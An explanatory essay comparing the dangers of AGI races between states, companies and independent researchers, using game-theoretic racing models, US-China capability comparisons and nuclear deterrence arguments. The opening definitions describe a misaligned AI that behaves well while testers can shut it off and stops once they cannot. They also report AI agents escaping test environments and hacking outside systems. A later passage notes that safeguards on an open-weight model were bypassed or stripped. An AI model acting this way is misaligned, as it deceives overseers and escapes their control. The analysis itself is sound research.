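# Races to build AGI between states, companies and independent researchers, and the case for a world government

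## The question, and who builds advanced AI today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Researchers disagree about how dangerous it would be to build, and part of that disagreement is about who builds it and how hard they compete. The first question is whether AGI is more dangerous when rival states race to build it than when companies do, or independent researchers working alone or in small groups. The second is whether safety requires a world government, meaning a single authority over all states with the power to make and enforce binding law. Some people think it does, because they believe no treaty among sovereign states could reliably stop one of them from building AGI unsafely or in secret.

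A government can shut down a company or arrest a hobbyist inside its own borders, but it has no such power over a rival state with nuclear weapons. So the more of the danger comes from states, the less national law can do about it, and the stronger the case for some authority above them.

### The terms

The key word in the definition of AGI is "general". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, could only play Go. An AGI could play Go, draft the tournament's sponsorship contract, diagnose a player's illness and write the broadcaster's software, each about as well as the best people in those trades.

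Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Chess engines have long been far better than grandmasters, but only at chess. A superintelligence would be that much better than human experts at physics, persuasion and military planning too.

An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Suppose a laboratory's AI takes six months to design a better one, that AI takes three months to design its successor, and the successor takes six weeks to design the next. If the time kept halving forever, the entire infinite series would take only a year. In practice, something would slow it down, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take, but researchers disagree about how soon that would happen.

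By the same arithmetic, a small lead might matter a great deal. Eleven months in, the leader in this example has its third successor system, while a rival who began six months later is still waiting for its first. Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that a rival only months behind could be many technological generations behind. That could give the leader a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to disarm or dominate every rival. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but it did not make that monopoly permanent. Shulman and Armstrong thought that, if the speed-up were large, the winner of an intelligence explosion could secure its monopoly with far less spending and far fewer deaths than the Americans would have needed to secure theirs.

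Misaligned AI pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. In a possible mild example from October 2026, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the flagship model of the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and found that it repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The model may just be unreliable, so this is weak evidence that it has goals of its own. Shulman and Armstrong describe the case that worries people more. Resources and protection from attack are useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well while its testers could still switch it off, and to stop once they could not. Passing a safety test while weak would then be little evidence of how a system would behave once it was strong.

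Loss of control is the outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers disclosed cases of AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked into outside systems (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, a 2026 Wired article republished by ChinaTechNews). Such an escape is not loss of control as long as someone can still shut the agent down. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) illustrates loss of control with an analogy from his fellow historian Matthew Lowenstein. The number of farm horses in America fell from a peak of roughly 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974. Humans, the more intelligent species, bore the horses no malice but no longer found them useful, and the horses had no say in what happened to them.

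Losing control of an AI is a different danger from someone using it to gain a decisive advantage. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still give that owner power over everyone else, and Shulman and Armstrong name permanent totalitarianism as one possible result. If nobody could control the AI, it would be as much a disaster for the winner of the race as for the losers.

### Who builds it now

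Companies build nearly all advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities jointly produced five, and universities alone produced one. By country, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea five. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. No government laboratory appears among the twenty organisations in the ranking. However, the research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so the list is not complete, and it would not include a secret state project.

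A few US companies lead the development of advanced AI: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and on that index every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Much of this lead comes from compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest data centre it knows of, which serves Anthropic, cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI calculates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about a tenth of the world total in Stanford HAI's figures.

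OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. US law applies to all five companies, which helps anyone who hopes to govern AGI through its hardware.

Chinese companies are several months behind US ones, though the size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, ranging from four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), examined Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and judged it about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of six months. On cyber skills alone, CAISI judged it similar to an Anthropic model from February, a gap of four months.

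Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some observers decided that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps) in the rankings of the evaluator Arena. A week later, British and American government testers published much weaker results for K3 in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Given 41 known software flaws to exploit, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on 20. Arena ranks models by users' votes on the answers they prefer. Those votes are a fair guide to what customers will like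 but a poor guide to performance on long, difficult tasks, which matters more for a question about AGI.

The autumn figures fit an estimate of about half a year. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Anthropic had announced the same ability in its Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier, and had considered that model risky enough to restrict it to trusted defenders. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test or that companies have announced, so the real gap is wider if US companies are keeping stronger systems to themselves.

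Half a year is a surprisingly small gap given the difference in resources. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Copying may be one reason the gap is so small. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees say federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. The committees are not neutral, and copying may not fully explain China's progress in catching up. But to the extent that they are right, that progress depends partly on America's and would be slower without American models to copy.

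China leads in open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable of these at its release, and Lee and Barry rank GLM-5.3 first on cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems.

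Governments mostly buy, fund and regulate AI rather than build it, and the US government has regulated it fairly little. Ferguson describes a March 2026 framework in which the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body for AI, and a 2 June order that asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. He puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, less than the pay of one senior researcher at a top company.

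China's government is more involved in funding AI. According to Quartz's summary of the AI Index, private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI against $285.9 billion in the United States, but Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000. The House committees add that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, and that China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This support makes it harder to separate states from companies. A firm like Zhipu counts as a company because it sells a product and competes for customers, but a firm that depends on state money may have trouble refusing the state's requests.

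Independent researchers and small groups mostly start from models the companies release. They cannot pay for a leading model of their own, but they can download one and change it. The House committees estimate that a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, without altering the model. It is harder to tell whether a small group could also make such a model much more capable. According to Zhipu's *GLM-5.3* page, the company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. So further work on a base model that anyone can download can add a good deal of ability. However, Zhipu has a large company's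 compute, and a few people with rented chips might get much less out of the same base.

### Where the comparison came from

The literature began with races between states. In a 2011 paper, Shulman and Armstrong asked how a race to an intelligence explosion would differ from the nuclear arms race and what would push governments into it. They outlined the paper on the blog of a book project about the "technological singularity", where the first commenter, thinking of IBM's part in the Blue Brain project, asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too.

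Brian Tomasik discussed both AI races and world government in a short essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He feared a race between governments, but thought it could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers. He suggested that the best hope might be a single world government with a monopoly on military development.

*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) sorts the possible builders of AGI into state, corporate and rogue actors. Rogue actors are individuals or groups with no national or corporate agenda, some malicious and others merely careless or curious. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy doubted that a lack of resources would permanently stop them from building AGI.

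These writers mostly treated the kinds of race as alternatives. Ferguson, writing in June 2026, sees two under way at once, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks the second makes the first worse, because the American companies would have less need to behave, in his phrase, like the mafia if the superpowers competed less.

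## How competition lowers safety: the racing model

Companies, governments and hobbyists would race to AGI for different reasons, but for all of them, safety work takes time, money and chips that they could use to get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this tradeoff. The model treats every competitor as a team, so it can be used to compare states and companies on the same terms.

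### The rules of the race

Suppose n teams compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

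The value of µ sets how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 2, differences in ability are worth up to two points. If µ is 0.1, ability hardly counts and the team that takes the most risk wins.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

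Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams face the same choice and pick the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to that team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so its expected gain is ε·es/µ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, disaster is now more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

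The 1/n term makes a crowded race dangerous. With ten teams, a team's precautions matter only if it wins, which happens one time in ten, and the rest of the time it has slowed down without any benefit.

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. A team with capability x is the strongest with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, so a strong team expects to win anyway and has more to lose from winning recklessly. Balancing gain against loss as before gives s·e(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/K, with K = e(n − 1) + 1, so stronger teams are more careful. The strongest team always wins, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak.

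In the final case, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, the runner-up's is 1.2, and enmity is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.54, so it would race. If the leader lowered its safety level to 0.75, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.45 to win. Winning would then be worth 0.45, the same as letting the leader win, so the runner-up would have no reason to compete.

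In general, if the leader's margin is Δ, the runner-up is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so the leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if the margin is larger than e. If the enmity in the example rises to 1 and the margin stays at 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3. The risk of disaster rises from 25% to 70%, though neither team's ability has changed.

To get the overall risk, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman average over all the capabilities the teams might have. These are the results, with K as above:

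| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own capability, x | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n+1)K) if µ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − [µ/(e(n+1))]·[1 − (1 − e/µ)ⁿ⁺¹] if e ≤ µ; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) |

### Two hostile states or five milder companies

The formulas allow a rough comparison of states with companies, here with µ set to 2. Two teams at full enmity represent a race between states, since a government might think a rival's superintelligence as bad as a catastrophe. Five or ten teams with an enmity of 0.4 represent a race between companies, since an executive who loses to another company loses a fortune but still lives under the same laws. All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the enmity of a government or a company.

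| Racers | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five companies, e = 0.4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| Ten companies, e = 0.4 | 50% | 60% | 58% |

With full information, two states that are bitter enemies run about the same risk as five companies that compete mildly, and ten such companies run more. Adding competitors can therefore raise the risk about as much as adding enmity. Two companies at an enmity of 0.4 would run a risk of only 19%, and five states at full enmity would run a risk of 67%. The two states and the five companies also run similar risks at µ = 4, where the figures are 23% and 22%.

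This conclusion depends on the guess about the companies' enmity. If that enmity is 0.8, the five companies' risk rises to 60%, well above that of the two states. An enmity that high is possible if the head of one laboratory sincerely believes that a rival laboratory would misuse AGI. So the model does not support the idea that states are more dangerous simply because they are hostile. Their hostility would have to be large enough to outweigh the larger number of companies.

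In this model, adding teams can lower the risk, though more enmity never does. When teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams makes it more likely that at least one is strong, and the strong team wins and is careful. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. The risk is already low under these conditions, however, so the result offers little reassurance about dangerous races.

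The most surprising result is that teams are always at least as safe when they know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know more. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners is worth the risk. When the teams are bitter enemies, knowing everyone's capability is usually less safe than knowing only one's own, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut corners. When they are less hostile, knowing everyone's capability can be safer, as it is for the ten companies.

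Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Teams are no longer that ignorant, because public rankings and government testers compare models soon after release, although companies may hold back stronger ones. The present race is somewhere between the last two columns, which differ by less than ten points in every row.

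### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real technology races involve luck, and a team with better people and more chips can still choose the wrong method. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), a lead raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The size of the increase depends on a number called decisiveness. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52% chance against one rival when decisiveness is 1 and a 69% chance when it is 8. When decisiveness is infinite, the leading team always wins, as in the 2013 model.

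Emery, Park and Trager find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. The harm from information also depends on decisiveness. Learning a rival's capability can reveal that the two are close, which makes both reckless, or that they are far apart, which lets both relax. Their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In it, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the relaxing effect is stronger and openness makes the race safer.

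It is unclear which side of that line AGI is on. The draft suggests that a race is decisive if progress comes mostly from adding compute to known methods, and less so if researchers are still searching among many paths. Chinese companies are only about half a year behind with far less compute, which suggests that compute isn't the only thing that determines who leads.

The same draft drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team may also have a powerful and badly made AI by the time the race ends. The risk is higher when the losers' safety counts too, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and every team has some incentive to leave the burden of precautions to others.

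A race that lasts years also gives teams time to react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is small, the firms race. If it is large, flat-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. In between, the same two firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

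Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon restraint. The 2013 result differs because it concerns a single decision, in which knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to hurry. In a long race, seeing a rival's progress also lets a team check that the rival is keeping its side of a bargain. An agreement therefore depends on teams being able to see each other's progress, even though this brings some of the danger that they will hurry.

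### The team that falls behind

In the 2013 model with full information, close races are the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this does not always hold. They model two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker but safer version, or deploy the strongest version it can build.

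The state that is behind gambles if the two are very hostile and it is still capable of winning, and in that case the danger falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or it is hopelessly behind, it does not gamble, and catching up raises the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and those far behind give up, but one slightly behind can win only by cutting across the course.

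China is roughly in that runner's position if the gap is about half a year, hostility is high, and Chinese leaders think AGI is worth taking big risks to get. A policy that kept China permanently just behind might then be more dangerous than either parity or a very large American lead. The model does not specify how large a lead would have to be to avoid this danger.

A little evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a laboratory race between two companies. In each round, a company chooses either safe development, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned, including the prize.

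For players who must pick one policy and stick to it, always playing unsafe is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk is below about 51%. Always playing safe is the only one if the maximum risk is above about 92%, and between those figures either can be an equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushed volunteers in a laboratory towards the unsafe option. The volunteers had far less at stake than a government and no advisers to restrain them, so the result supports the model's psychological assumptions more than it predicts what the Chinese or American government would do.

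Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that better safety technology can raise the total risk, because a state that would have waited may decide to deploy a risky technology once it becomes somewhat safer. This happens most easily when enmity is low. Bitter rivals are already taking large risks, so better safety technology is more likely to reduce their total risk.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

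People who think a race between the United States and China is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out when this description fits.

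Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that accelerates against a slower rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c.

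This example uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the danger is below 2.4 and when it is above 2.4.

| This country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 1 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Accelerate, c = 1 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Baseline, c = 4 | 6 | −0.4 |
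| Accelerate, c = 4 | 4.4 | 2 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better in both columns, so the two countries end up with 5 each when they could have had 6. When c is 4, a country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this second situation a trust dilemma.

The second equilibrium depends on a debatable assumption, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon list among the model's limitations. In the model, the full cost c applies as soon as one country accelerates, so the other adds no danger by following. If two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one, a country has some reason to stay careful even when its rival does not.

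In a repeated version of the model, the race runs over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Cooperation can then survive if each country threatens to accelerate for good once the other does. The threat works well while AGI is distant, because many rounds remain in which to punish a cheat. If AGI might arrive in the next round, a cheat may win before the punishment starts. So an agreement that held for years could become fragile just when it mattered most, unless by then both sides feared the danger enough to hold back even without the threat.

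*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a test of whether fear of disaster is large enough to make a country hold back when it expects its rival to do the same. If mutual restraint is worth 0, safe victory is worth W and disaster costs D, the country gains by building only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped is not about to lose.

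That last point is correct within the model but is less reassuring than it might seem, because the fear of losing comes back as soon as a country doubts that its rival has really stopped. The size of W is also open to dispute. One reader replied that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believed that might accept a very large risk.

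*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) revises the scoring rule of the 2013 model so that disaster can be worse than a rival's victory. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. Both pause out of self-interest if losing control would do enough harm, and both race if it would do little, especially when they are nearly level. Intermediate levels of harm produce the trust dilemma and a more awkward case, in which the leader is frightened enough to pause but the state behind takes the opportunity to race. That last result is consistent with Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's conclusion about where to expect trouble.

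Other choices may be worse than racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, begins with a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other, and mutual sabotage is the main equilibrium. Adding decisive new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry more unstable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared risks such as misaligned AI.

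All of these models are games between two states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two states and lists this as a limitation, since companies and smaller states may also be racing.

### Models of companies

Two papers from 2026 deal with companies directly, and both find that a race with more companies is more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

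Limiting resources such as compute lowers the risk only when the number of competitors is above the critical number. Below it, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk, because some of the extra goes to safety. A government that restricted chips without first counting the competitors could therefore raise the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how the risk of catastrophe changes with the number of laboratories in a race. Its baseline is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. The chance falls to 53% with two laboratories and rises to 81% with four or five. Because the 75% is an input, these results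 show how competition changes the risk but don't estimate how high it really is.

Gan separates two reasons why laboratories rush. Each laboratory bears only a share of the danger it creates, and each wants the commercial prize for being early. Together, these reasons make a laboratory require 33 times as large a cut in danger to accept each month of delay as the industry would if it decided as one. The desire for the prize accounts for most of the effect at these settings. If arriving early mattered half as much to who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize matters less and the shared danger matters more.

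The two papers differ over how much one cautious company can slow the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that when a firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer pace, its rivals slow down too, and everyone may gain. In Gan's model, when one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two only reduce the share of their compute they put into the race from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would be unwise to rely on one company's caution when the size of its effect depends this much on the model.

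### Safety, speed and the missing referee

All this work assumes a trade-off between safety and speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states explicitly that the arms race pushes every side towards the minimum of safety if alignment work slows the growth of capability. Some safety work, such as long testing before release, does slow it. Other work may help a developer compete, because an AI that ignores instructions is a poor product and a poor weapon. Abraham and colleagues add that hasty development might cause small early accidents, and that public anger could then slow the careless side. The more that safety and usefulness overlap, the less a race reduces safety. But the overlap is probably smallest for the danger that matters most here, an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because customers would have no complaint about it before then.

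In the 2013 model, each team also knows exactly how much danger it is choosing. Real developers have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. If each acts on its own guess, the one that most underestimates the danger will take the fewest precautions and is more likely to finish first. This is related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when teams are not hostile, so the model may understate the danger from many friendly competitors.

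The racers in the 2013 model have no authority above them, and this matters most for comparing states with companies. Gan tests what such an authority could do. A rule setting the same pace for all three laboratories, at the level best for them jointly, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. It would also cut capability research to 0.06% of compute and lengthen the time to arrival from 18 months to 69, which is close to a ban. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would lower the chance to 47%, still lower than one laboratory could achieve by almost stopping on its own.

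The rule has to cover speed as well as safety work. If every laboratory had to raise the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because the laboratories would also race harder. Six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for safety controls and audits, but Gan expects it to do little to slow the race because it is voluntary and doesn't limit speed.

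*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but this is hard to do beyond the borders of a sovereign state. In the worked example, the five companies and the two states ran about the same risk when no one regulated either group, but a legislature could lower only the companies' risk.

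## Why a race between states is dangerous, and whether one is under way

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, who wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of a race between states: defeat by the rival, war, and loss of control over the AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) add that whoever controls the winning AI could take over the winning state. States would start such a race because they believe a small lead in AI could become a decisive advantage.

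### How a few months could matter

Most military leads are small enough for the trailing state to tolerate. Shulman and Armstrong give the example of a state whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's but which can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They expect the danger from AI to come from the pace of invention, since an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into a lead of many generations of technology. A lead of one generation of weapons would probably not let a state safely disarm a nuclear power, but a lead of many generations might.

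Countries have had leads of that length before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. The gap between American and Chinese AI is about half a year, so it would give a decisive advantage only if the intelligence explosion were very fast.

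Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. The leap has to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or intervene before it was complete. It also has to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear states from attacking each other. The case for racing therefore depends mostly on superintelligence, because AGI alone might not meet these conditions. A country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and others could do the same.

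If a government believes that both conditions hold, its rival's success looks like a threat to its survival, even if the rival has promised never to use the advantage, because nothing would hold the rival to that promise. So the government starts its own programme, and the rival notices, draws the same conclusion and speeds up. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. Each has reason to hide its work, which leaves the other to assume the worst. Each also has reason to accept more danger from its own AI, because finishing second looks as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the racing model.

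Companies also keep secrets and cut corners, but a company would face prosecution for bombing a rival's data centre, whereas a government considering such an attack has to worry mainly about retaliation.

### Defeat

At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. Supporters of racing see that as a reason to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety if necessary, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

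Rendall and colleagues reply that a lot would have to go right for this plan to work. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more losses than the United States could bear. The American government would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

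A state may also lose its lead to espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run a national superintelligence programme, the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is right, faster American research also speeds up China's, at least until the laboratories become much more secure.

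The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy. Nuclear-armed North Korea has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, yet neither country could safely invade it. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

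To escape this, a country with AGI would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Even if the strike had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work in only 37% of attempts.

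A defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and pick out the real warheads among decoys. Even if it could, the enemy might smuggle small bombs into the defender's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They suggest that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection, writing that if AI could do anything physics allows, no defence would help, but racing would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

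Fearon's argument is strongest when the lead is a few months. The leader would have to build and deploy new sensors, weapons and defences on an enormous scale, while the weaker side would need only a few of its warheads to survive an attack. His argument is weaker if AI could speed up manufacturing as much as research.

### War

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the same collection, thinks stability depends more on leaders' expectations about AGI than on how close it actually is. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to build an AI that could disarm it might launch a preventive attack to stop the project.

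Katzke and Futerman think that anyone who believes the case for racing should expect a serious risk of attack by rivals. A state could race without that risk only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or expected to win themselves. But the case for racing assumes that rivals do understand, and a project that needs huge data centres would be hard to hide. If the rivals expect to win, the race is close and the state that started it may lose.

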